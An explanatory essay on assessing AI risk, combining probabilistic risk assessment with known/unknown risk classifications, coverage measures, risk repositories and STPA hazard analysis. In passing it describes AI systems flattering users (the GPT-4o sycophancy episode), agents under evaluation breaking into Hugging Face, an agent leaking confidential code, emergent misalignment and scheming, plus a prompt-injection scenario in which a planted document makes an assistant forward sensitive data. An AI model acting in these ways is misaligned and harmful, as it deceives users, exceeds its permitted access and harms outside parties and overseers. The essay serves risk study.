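# Combining lists of known and unknown AI risks with probabilistic risk assessment

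## What a risk assessment asks: what could happen, how likely and how severe

Risk assessment means working out what harm an activity or technology could cause, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Its numerical form, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries in the mid-twentieth century, and chemical manufacturers later adopted it. An analyst who uses PRA lists the ways things could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and combines the results. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to apply the method to general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

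A risk assessment has two parts. The first is to list what could go wrong and record how well people understand each risk. The second is to estimate in numbers how likely and how severe each risk is. European regulators already expect both. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on the companies that sign it to model and estimate the gravest risks of their AI models using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the code doesn't define these methods, and the field has no consensus on what they are.

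### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981) use the ocean as an example. It is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the crossing is very risky in a rowboat and hardly risky in a large liner. In AI, the hazard may be a capability, such as skill at finding security holes in software, or a fault, such as a tendency to state falsehoods with confidence. Jackson and colleagues stress that a capability is only a source of risk. If a model does well on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items used to score AI models) for writing attack code, we still don't know who would use the code, what they would target or how much damage they would do.

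*Harm* is the injury or loss itself, and a *scenario* is a described sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) gives an example. The hazard is that an AI assistant, which answers questions from a store of documents, can add outside documents to that store. An attacker plants a document that contains hidden instructions. The assistant adds it to the store, later retrieves it while handling a routine query, and follows the instructions by forwarding sensitive data to an outsider. The harm is the breach of confidentiality.

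*Likelihood* depends on how the analyst defines the event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes the chance that one particular interaction with an AI system causes harm from the chance that at least one interaction does so during a year. Suppose that one conversation in a million with a chatbot causes serious harm, independently of the others. Over a year with a million conversations, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With ten million conversations, it is nearly certain. A likelihood therefore means little unless the analyst says how many people and how much time it covers.

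*Severity* is the size of the harm if the scenario occurs, in deaths, money or another stated unit. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Many assessments describe severity in words instead. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) considers a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others, and rates the severity as "critical" because several people could suffer physical or mental injury.

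*Risk* is then the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The AI Act defines it this way, and an international standard on product safety and the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) use nearly the same definition. These sources agree a little less than they seem to, because the definition leaves open whose harms count. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), the AI Act is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, while the general ISO vocabulary for risk management centres on an organisation's objectives. Two analysts who start from these different concerns will list different risks, even before they estimate anything.

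### Chance and ignorance

An analyst can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatory uncertainty* comes from chance, as in the roll of a die whose faces are all known, while *epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, as when nobody has seen some of the die's faces.

Language models involve both kinds of uncertainty. A model usually picks each next word at random from a weighted set of candidates, so it may refuse the same dangerous request nine times and answer it the tenth. This uncertainty is aleatory, and a tester can measure how often the model answers by repeating the request. Uncertainty about whether a newly trained model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon is epistemic, because the developer may not know the answer but more research might uncover it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because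 their tests could not rule out such help.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that most of the uncertainty about advanced AI is epistemic. They attribute it to the short historical record, outside researchers' lack of access, and the fact that even developers struggle to explain what their models do.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* treats probability as a tool made for chance variation and notes that specialists disagree about how to use it to represent ignorance. Kaplan and Garrick thought probability could express ignorance, and wrote that when data are short, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which they defined with a lottery. Giving a claim a probability of 0.632 means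 being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000.

They also showed how to keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart in one statement. The analyst treats the frequency as a real but unknown number and assigns probabilities to its possible values. For example, an analyst might say, "I am 90% confident that the model answers fewer than one in 10,000 of these requests." The one in 10,000 expresses uncertainty due to chance, and the 90% expresses uncertainty due to the analyst's limited knowledge. The statement makes sense because the analyst and the listener both know which requests are meant. If nobody had described the event, it would be much harder to say what the 90% referred to.

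### Three questions and a table

Kaplan and Garrick wrote for a field that could not agree on its central word. Kaplan later recalled, in a talk published as *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), that the Society for Risk Analysis had set up a committee to define "risk", and that the committee worked for four years and gave up. The two engineers proposed that a risk analysis consists of the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? They wrote each set of answers as a triplet ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩, where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequence, and they defined the risk R as the whole set:

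R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In practice the set is a table with one row for each scenario. The table below is an invented example for a company that lets an AI assistant handle its customer service.

| Scenario | Likelihood per year | Consequence | Likelihood of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant promises refunds that the company has to honour | 50% | $10,000 | 55.1% |
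| A planted document makes the assistant send out customer records | 5% | $1 million | 5.1% |
| An intruder uses the assistant's access rights to shut down payments | 0.1% | $50 million | 0.1% |

The last column adds up the likelihoods from the bottom row, assuming no two scenarios happen together. Plotting this total against the size of the loss gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They preferred the curve to the common shortcut of multiplying probability by consequence, which can give the same result for very different losses. In the table, the leaked records and the payment shutdown both come to $50,000 a year, yet the company might absorb a $1 million loss but go bankrupt over a $50 million one.

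Each probability pᵢ and consequence xᵢ belongs to a scenario sᵢ, so a scenario the analyst never thought of has no row in the table. If the company's analyst had overlooked the payment shutdown, the calculated expected yearly loss would have been $55,000 instead of $105,000, and the worst loss in the table would have been $1 million instead of $50 million. Checking the remaining numbers would not reveal the mistake, because they would be as sound as before. A bad estimate is easier to catch, since a reviewer who sees "0.1%" can object to it.

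Kaplan and Garrick argue that risk depends on what the observer knows, using a story about some people in Los Angeles who put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If someone had asked the man whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said of course not. The story also illustrates the problem of an incomplete list, since he missed the danger because he had not considered snakes at all, rather than because he had underestimated their probability.

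Kaplan and Garrick's first version of the definition covers only the scenarios "we can think of". By 1997 Kaplan had added a small c to the formula, for "complete", and explained that the analyst wants all the possible scenarios, or at least the important ones. That describes the goal but gives the analyst no way to know when they have reached it. The usual remedy, which Kaplan and Garrick proposed, is to add a row for all other scenarios. This row needs a probability and a consequence like any other. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a current textbook, still teaches this remedy on the ground that there are infinitely many possible scenarios.

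### Why the list matters more for AI than for a reactor

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The analysts broke possible accidents into smaller events, such as a pipe break, gave each event a probability, and combined the probabilities using logical diagrams called fault trees and event trees. The approach depends on engineers knowing beforehand, at least broadly, how the plant can fail. Jackson and colleagues consider that assumption a poor fit for AI, and several reasons support their view.

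A reactor does one job at one site with trained staff, whereas the same general-purpose model may write software and give medical advice to strangers. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. Outcomes also depend on people outside the developer's control, including those who want to cause harm.

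Engineers can also analyze a power network by its parts. Wisakanto and colleagues describe how an assessor draws the generators, lines, transformers and breakers, notes how they connect, and combines their failure rates. Modern AI models have no such parts. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model's output fits the data, which is why Touzet and colleagues speak of models as "grown", and attempts to find separately understandable pieces inside them have had limited success. The analyst therefore has no failure rates to combine and, more fundamentally, no parts list. Going through such a list and asking how each part might break is a good way to discover scenarios.

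Records of past failures are also incomplete. Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues complained that developers publicise successes more readily than failures, that incident reports often omit which AI tools or capabilities were involved, and that databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. The problem may get worse as AI becomes an ordinary part of cyberattacks, because researchers will find it harder to tell what attackers could have done without it.

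Even a good record would go out of date, because each new model behaves differently from the last. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that, over the previous year, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete had grown from under ten minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour. A list of scenarios written for the weaker agents would have omitted any that only the stronger ones made possible. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. They add that an AI system can find and exploit ways of failing that its designers never considered.

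It is also less clear what belongs on a list of AI hazards than on a list of physical failures such as pipe breaks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the safety arguments that AI developers make for their systems, discusses goal misspecification, where the objective given to a system only approximates what its developers want. Safety researchers widely accept this as a hazard, but the paper raises the question of whether it is a hazard in every system or only in a superintelligent system that is deliberately scheming.

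Critics said that even the Reactor Safety Study's list of accidents was bound to be incomplete, and Kaplan and Garrick admitted that the critics had a point. But nuclear engineers had a fixed design to work through and a growing record of operation to compare with their list. Assessors of general-purpose AI have much less of either.

### How the two tasks came together in AI safety

Touzet and colleagues found in December 2025 that most existing studies built scenarios or estimated risk without combining the two, and that researchers tended to quantify whatever they could measure. They argue that both are needed, because estimates alone give an incomplete picture and someone who has to weigh one danger against another can make little use of scenarios without numbers.

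Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, had combined the two in April of that year. They added to a PRA framework for AI a matrix that sorts risks by whether assessors are aware of them and whether they understand them, from "known knowns" to "unknown unknowns". Assessors use the matrix to choose their methods, measuring familiar risks and exploring unfamiliar ones. Their estimates are ranges, often a factor of ten wide, rather than single figures. The framework's designers say that nobody can enumerate all the ways in which AI could cause harm. They chose what they call "a mediocre answer to the right question", covering many kinds of harm roughly rather than studying a few in depth.

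*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, using the matrix to judge which kinds of risk they cover and PRA to judge how they quantify it. Of these benchmarks, 81% test only for risks that their designers had defined in advance, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which carry no information about severity. The paper largely keeps these two findings separate. It does suggest that anyone who uses a benchmark score to judge real-world risk should add a safety margin for what the benchmark omits, but it leaves the size of the margin to expert judgement and each field's tolerance for risk.

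A margin of that kind is hard to set because analysts can estimate likelihood and severity only for scenarios that somebody has listed, and nobody can show that a list for general-purpose AI is complete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when the set of possible outcomes is undetermined. Analysts may also favor harms they know how to measure when they make the list, and readers may then mistake the total for the whole risk.

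## Sorting risks by what is known about them

Assessors who cannot list every risk can still record how much is known about each risk they list. The awareness-understanding matrix of Wisakanto and colleagues sorts risks into four classes, each with its own methods of investigation.

| Class | Aware? | Understood? | Example | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Yes | Yes | A system exploits a loophole in its training objective in the same way every time | Measure it |
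| Known unknown | Yes | No | Larger models suddenly gain abilities, and nobody can say which | Model scenarios, run simulations, project future threats |
| Unknown known | No | Yes | A test suite leaves out an edge case that theory already covers | Review assumptions, test more rigorously, monitor the system in use |
| Unknown unknown | No | No | Several factors combine to cause a failure that nobody had reason to expect | Explore ways of failing, revise the threat model, repeat the assessment |

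Yu and colleagues, who use the same two axes, count a risk as "understood" when people have empirical knowledge of it or have verified how the system fails. If a tester can get a model to invent a court case in nine attempts out of ten, week after week, that failure is a known known, even if nobody can explain why the model does it.

Wisakanto and colleagues expect the technical side of AI to contain mostly known knowns, even though they think the internal workings of models are hard to interpret. Both can be true if understanding a risk only requires measuring it. They add that even a known known can vary with the state of the system, so a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Known unknowns become more common once people use the system, and the effects on society include risks that nobody has recognised or understood.

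### Where the scheme came from

The vocabulary is several decades older than AI safety. In 1955 the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham drew a similar two-by-two grid, the Johari window, to separate what people know about themselves from what others know about them. By the late 1960s American weapons developers were talking about "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", and in 1969 *Fortune* used the industry's abbreviation, "unk-unks", in a headline about Lockheed. In 1979 an engineer testifying to a Canadian inquiry into uranium mining gave definitions that would suit a risk assessor today. He or she defined known unknowns as conditions that people could reasonably anticipate but could not quantify from past experience. Unknown unknowns were conditions that people had no reason to expect from either experience or theory.

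Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the terms famous in February 2002, when a journalist asked him about reports that found no direct link between Iraq and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. In his 2011 memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he recalls hearing a version of the phrase from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when the two served on a commission on ballistic missiles in the late 1990s. Members of the commission worried about intelligence briefers who concluded that an activity was not happening because they had no information about it. A risk assessor makes the same mistake by treating a scenario that is missing from the table as having zero probability.

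Rumsfeld's remark had only three classes. In 2004 the philosopher Slavoj Žižek added a fourth, the unknown known, meaning something that people know but refuse to acknowledge. Rumsfeld was sorting facts and gaps in knowledge, whereas the classes are now used to sort risks. His example of a known unknown was the extent of Iran's nuclear programme, which was already a fact that someone could discover. With a sudden jump in a future model's abilities, there may be nothing to discover until someone trains the model.

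### Knight and Stirling

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) distinguished what people can measure from what they cannot. He used "risk" for cases where someone knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to such a group. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer will estimate the outcome, and probably judge how reliable that estimate is, but has no large set of similar decisions to check either against.

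The distinction matters in business because an insurer can pool thousands of measurable risks and turn the losses into a predictable cost. Knight thought the boundary was gradual. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique and that cases range from near-identical fire hazards to one-off judgements. An AI company could treat wrong answers about refunds as a Knightian risk after a million customer conversations, but not the chance that a radically new system escapes its control.

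Knight's manufacturer can at least name the possible outcomes, such as a profit or a loss of some size. Knight mentions events that nobody could name in only one sentence, added "for completeness", and describes them as "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. His distinction therefore mostly divides risks that are already on the list and is little help with those missing from it.

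In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, the science policy researcher Stirling (2012) uses one axis for how confident people are about the list of possibilities and another for how confident they are about the probabilities.

| | Confident about probabilities | Not confident about probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident about possibilities** | Risk | Uncertainty |
| **Not confident about possibilities** | Ambiguity | Ignorance |

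Unknown unknowns belong under ignorance. In what Stirling calls ambiguity, the probabilities may be known, but people disagree about what counts as harm, and may still disagree after the event has happened. People who argue about genetically modified crops, for example, often disagree about whether the harm that matters is to human health, ecosystems, local food cultures or farmers who lose control of their seed. A better estimate of any one of these harms would not settle which of them to count.

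In an earlier article for *Nature*, Stirling matched methods to these conditions. Under uncertainty, experts can set out optimistic and pessimistic interpretations separately, each with its assumptions. Under ambiguity, they can have people with different views score the same options and show how their rankings differ. Under ignorance, decision-makers can ask how easily they could reverse a choice, and keep alternatives available in case they need them.

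The article also gives a reason to be suspicious when a subject appears to belong in the "risk" box. It compares 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of the studies gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none at all, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, enough to support almost any ranking of the technologies. Someone who read only one study could easily have thought the costs were well understood.

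The choice of scheme can change what an assessor does next. For example, a company might use an AI model to rank job applicants and find, from tests on thousands of applications, that the model marks down people who have taken career breaks by a steady, predictable amount. In the awareness-understanding matrix, this is a known known. Knight would call it a risk, because the company has a large group of similar cases. Stirling might call it ambiguity, because the company thinks it is fair to reward recent experience and its critics think the ranking penalises parents. An assessor using the matrix would measure the effect more precisely, while one following Stirling would bring the two sides together to argue about what fairness requires. Stirling's approach seems more useful here, since nobody disputes the measurement.

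Stirling's scheme also divides known unknowns into two conditions. The first is uncertainty, where an assessor can describe what a more capable model might do but not say how likely it is, and the second is ignorance, where the assessor can do neither. The matrix puts both under one heading, although only a possibility that the assessor can describe could have a row in a table of scenarios.

### Known to whom?

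Rumsfeld gives the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example of an unknown unknown, perhaps the most horrific America has experienced. But the hijackers knew the plan, so the attacks can have been an unknown unknown only for particular people at a particular time.

The same is true of technological hazards. Stirling describes how dissenters warned early on that apparently harmless industrial chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, when no formal assessment listed this as a possible risk. Whether the damage was "known" depends on whether one asks the dissenters or the regulators. Stirling accepts this kind of dependence and says his matrix describes people's subjective view of their knowledge, not its objective quality.

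It is useful to say whether an AI risk is unknown to one developer, to the whole research field or to everyone. A developer can address its own ignorance by reading and asking outsiders, but if the whole field is ignorant, new research is needed. It is very hard to prove that a risk was unknown to everyone, because that would require searching everything anyone had written or thought, while a single earlier warning would refute the claim.

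It is easy to put a risk in the wrong category. One example is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with their mistakes. Yu and colleagues cite its discovery by Perez and colleagues in 2022 as an example of finding an unknown unknown. But Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, trace the concern back to Cotra, who suggested in 2021 that training on human judgements could produce answers that appeal to the people rating them but are wrong. At least one person was therefore aware of the risk before Perez and colleagues found it in tests.

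The label is easier to defend as a description of the search. Perez and colleagues used language models to write the test questions, and an open-ended search like this can find behaviour its designers had not specified. Yu and colleagues do say that their categories depend on the scope of each benchmark. But such a search will also find behaviour that somebody predicted, so using one doesn't show what people knew beforehand.

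Nobody can give an example of their own current unknown unknowns, because naming one makes them aware of it. They can name a past one or someone else's. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid this contradiction by describing the class, failures that arise from complex and unanticipated combinations of factors, without naming a member of it. If an assessor fills the "unknown unknowns" box with specific current worries, those worries are known unknowns, and the box no longer represents the risks that the list leaves out.

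### How much detail?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Yu and colleagues classify tests that use a fixed set of jailbreaks as tests for known knowns, and tests that search for new ones as tests for known unknowns. Both concern the same type of risk, but in the second case nobody has yet seen the particular prompt that will work.

An assessor can move almost any risk between classes by changing how detailed its description is, so calling a risk "known" or "unknown" is meaningful only at a fixed level of detail. "The system will do something harmful" covers every possible surprise, which leaves nothing unknown. But if the description has to include the exact words of the attack, the date and the victim, nearly every future event is unknown.

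A sensible level of detail is one at which the description would change what somebody does. "Attackers will find new jailbreaks" is enough to justify monitoring conversations and paying people to search for weaknesses, but not enough to write a filter that blocks the next jailbreak. So a team deciding whether to set up monitoring can treat the next jailbreak as known, while a team writing the filter has to treat it as unknown.

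### Unknown knowns are several different things

It is hard to see how people could understand a risk without being aware of it. Rumsfeld gave two incompatible definitions of an unknown known in Errol Morris's 2013 documentary *The Unknown Known*. He first defined it as something you think you know that turns out to be false, and later as something you know without realizing it.

Writers on AI use the term for knowledge that exists in other fields. Yu and colleagues give the example of distribution shift, the loss of performance when a model meets data unlike the data it trained on. Machine-learning researchers have studied the problem extensively, but safety tests rarely cover it. People who write safety tests can close this gap by reading research from other fields.

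Three engineering examples from the magazine Aerospace America add further kinds. NASA launched the Challenger space shuttle in 1986 after concerns about that morning's low temperature had been raised and discarded. More reading would not have helped, because NASA already had the information and needed someone with the authority to act on it. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because people assumed that all the teams were using the same units, a false belief that a check could have exposed. The third example is an experienced engineer who senses that a design "feels wrong" before any simulation confirms it. This hunch may be real knowledge, but colleagues can use it only if the organisation takes hunches seriously.

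The methods that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for this class suit some of these situations better than others. A review of assumptions might well catch a mix-up over units, but it would help much less when managers have already heard a warning and overruled it. "Unknown known" is therefore too broad to guide an investigation until the assessor says where the knowledge is and what keeps people from using it.

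### Three AI cases

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Researchers had already written about the problem in some detail. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised for mistakes they had not made. Claude 1.3 did so on 98% of questions. The team also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for an Anthropic dataset. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature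 changed the probability by more than about 6%.

OpenAI knew about the risk as well. The company wrote that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and that its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. But none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released the model because the results of the automated tests and of a trial with a small number of users looked good.

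Described broadly as "assistants flatter people", this risk was a known known for the field. For OpenAI's release process it comes closest to an unknown known, though the fit is poor because people at the company were aware of the risk. They had not developed a test for it, and when the testers' impressions conflicted with the numbers, the company went with the numbers. The class changes again if the risk is described more specifically. OpenAI thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have caused the problem in combination. One of them was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped to weaken the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Nobody at the company seems to have foreseen that interaction.

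The cause of this behaviour is still only partly understood, so it can be a known unknown even when the behaviour itself is a known known. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the idea that human ratings teach models to flatter. In three datasets, people preferred answers that were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

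**Emergent misalignment.** In early 2025 researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code, meaning they trained them further on a small set of examples. The models began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

Before emergent misalignment was discovered, researchers already knew that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards. Yu and colleagues class a benchmark on how fine-tuning affects safety as one for known unknowns. In those broad terms, emergent misalignment was a surprising example of an expected type of risk. The narrower claim, that training a model on one bad habit would make it behave badly in general, is a better candidate for an unknown unknown. But Yu and colleagues made their classification in 2026, after the discovery, so it is not evidence of what people expected beforehand. The example of Cotra and sycophancy is a reason to be cautious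 about saying that nobody had thought of this effect.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fifteen months earlier, Wisakanto and colleagues had listed two relevant hazards: safety measures that work in testing may fail or be circumvented once a system is in use, and AI systems may coordinate with each other in harmful ways.

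The general type of event was therefore on a public list, which makes it a known unknown for the field. But the match is loose. The entry about safety measures describes a failure after testing, whereas these agents were still being tested, and neither entry identifies an outside company as the likely victim. The list would have given an evaluator a reason to check how well the agents were contained, but little guidance on whom to warn. We also cannot tell from the list what OpenAI's own evaluators expected.

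People who use the same matrix would disagree about which class a risk belongs in. Yu and colleagues classified harmful behaviour that arises spontaneously among interacting agents as an unknown unknown, a year after Wisakanto and colleagues named such behaviour as a hazard.

### Choosing a method without ranking the risks

These disagreements matter less if the classes are meant to guide what to do next than if they are meant to be permanent facts about risks. A developer that knows about sycophancy and can measure it should do so before each release, and OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it was adding such tests. A developer that expects new jailbreaks but cannot describe them should pay for a search for them. Someone who suspects that another department or field has the relevant knowledge should ask there. The assessor can make these choices without deciding what everyone else knew.

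Sorting risks this way does not show which are largest, because neither axis measures likelihood or severity. Stirling mentions road safety and airline safety as suited to ordinary statistical methods. Both are known knowns, yet road accidents kill far more people. Similarly, sycophancy in a chatbot with a hundred users belongs to the same class as sycophancy in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

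Unknown unknowns are not necessarily the worst risks. A failure that nobody imagined may be as minor as a chatbot replying in the wrong language. The engineer at the uranium inquiry thought that unknown unknowns posed a potentially greater risk simply because nobody could anticipate them, and Rumsfeld said that history showed them to be the difficult ones. Surprise does make a harm worse, since nobody has prepared for it, but people remember the disastrous surprises and forget the trivial ones. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an "ample buffer" for unknown unknowns, but even sorting every risk correctly would not tell an assessor how large to make it.

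## How much of the risk a list covers

The right size for that buffer depends on how much the list leaves out. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant risks that a list or test suite includes. A coverage figure may be a share of the categories in a taxonomy, of the possible scenarios or of the expected harm, and these shares can differ greatly.

Suppose a developer sorts a chatbot's risks into ten categories and tests for nine of them. Each of the nine carries $10,000 of expected harm (likelihood times severity) a year, and the untested tenth carries $810,000. The developer can truthfully report 90% coverage, because nine of the ten categories have tests. But those nine account for only $90,000 of the $900,000 total, so the tests cover 10% of the expected harm.

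Coverage by category is easy to calculate because the categories already exist, but redrawing them can easily change the result even if the tests stay the same. If the developer splits the untested category into eleven narrower ones, coverage drops from 90% (nine of ten) to 45% (nine of twenty).

The designers of AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, took its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. According to Yu and colleagues, they compared three earlier benchmarks with this taxonomy and found that the most comprehensive covered 71% of the categories at one level of detail. The gaps included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups. The 71% is a share of what regulators and companies had written down, so a risk that none of them had thought of would not lower it. The figure also doesn't measure harm, so the missing 29% of categories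 could account for a tenth of the harm or nine-tenths.

Coverage by scenario is harder to measure because there is no fixed number of scenarios. A suite of 500 prompts covers practically none of them if every wording of a request for help with fraud counts as a separate scenario, but a single prompt is enough if "the chatbot helps with fraud" counts as one. A tester can still identify which kinds of scenario are missing. For example, AIR 2024 tests models with one question at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over a long conversation, even in the categories it covers.

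Someone deciding whether to release a system would most like to know its coverage by expected harm. This was easy to calculate in the invented case because the example supplied the figure for the untested category. A real developer would have at best a rough estimate for that category, and none for harm outside all ten categories. The developer can therefore calculate coverage only as a share of the harm already on the list. If the estimates are sound, that share is an upper limit, since any unlisted harm would make the true share smaller.

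### Collecting what others have published

One way to make a list is to gather the risks that other people have described. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) did this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their search for documents that classify AI risks across more than one sector returned 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their choices and helped them judge when further screening was unlikely to find anything useful. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended others, and 31 of those qualified.

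The 2026 edition of the paper counts 1,725 risk categories and subcategories from these 74 documents, sorted into 24 subdomains such as fraud, environmental harm and overreliance on AI. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version of the database, released in August 2024, had about 770 entries. Version 4, the current one, came out in December 2025 and added nine documents and about 200 entries.

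The 1,725 entries overlap, because many documents describe the same risk in different words. Some documents also use one word for several risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens. When Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries by cause, they set aside 87 that did not describe a risk, including one that was only the heading "Governance - Regulation".

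The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and individual documents cover between one and 20. A company that uses a single published framework as its checklist will therefore probably omit most of the kinds of risk that other people have already described. Only 7% of the documents discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, the kind of risk that materialised when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

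Even these figures measure coverage of published risks only. When the first version came out, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced that the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. That 30% does not include risks that every framework missed.

Slattery and colleagues also left out some published risks by excluding documents that weren't in English or that covered only one sector, location, category of risk or very specific tool. They suggest that someone working in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, may do better with a specialised taxonomy. Their repository doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has separately asked 272 experts to rank AI risks by severity.

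A collection like this is a good way to find risks that people in another field have already written about, which are one kind of unknown known. It can't show how a general risk would arise in a particular company's system, which may have weaknesses that no published document mentions.

### Deriving hazards from a model of the system

An analyst can instead start from the system and work out how it could become unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but described no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius tried out System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method used in aviation, rail and the car industry.

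STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. Someone or something should have kept a process within safe limits and did not. The analysis has four stages:

1. The analyst lists the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA defines a hazard a little more narrowly than usual, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.
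2. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each process. A controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI model. Arrows show the commands that each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
3. For every command, the analyst asks whether it could cause a hazard by being absent, by being given when it does harm, by coming at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by lasting too long or too short a time. Each "yes" is an *unsafe control action*.
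4. The analyst works out why each unsafe control action might occur.

Mylius applied this to an imaginary AI company whose staff use an AI agent for research. The agent can read confidential code, and the company fears the agent will leak it. One command in the diagram is to shut the agent down. The responsible team might fail to give this command during a leak, give it when nothing has leaked, give it too late, or keep the agent switched off long after solving the problem.

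The fourth stage produced a plausible reason for a late shutdown. The team detects an attempted leak, but managers want an important project finished. The security staff lack the authority to overrule them, and the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough. No component has broken, so an analyst who checked how each part might fail could easily miss this scenario. AI models also lack a parts list, but STPA at least partly gets around this because its diagram treats the model as a single box and shows the people and software around it.

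The method gives the analyst a definite set of questions. A diagram with 25 commands produces 100. A reviewer can check that the analyst has answered every one, but this shows complete coverage only of the questions that the diagram generates.

Anything left out of the first two stages will also be missing from the rest of the analysis. Mylius began with a threat model that already contained 18 hazards and followed one of them through. All six losses in the example fall on the AI company itself: intellectual property, productivity, reputation, money, legal trouble and the ability to operate. If the agent broke into another firm's computers, as happened to Hugging Face, the damage to that firm would enter the analysis only through the AI company's reputation or legal bills. Mylius notes that a full analysis could include other people's losses. An analyst would first have to identify those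 losses, and a collection of published risks is a sensible place to look. Mylius's inputs to STPA include risk domains that a company has already identified.

STPA is qualitative, so the analyst gets many scenarios and no likelihoods. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available method when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. The analyst can at least trace each scenario back to a loss and begin with the losses people fear most.

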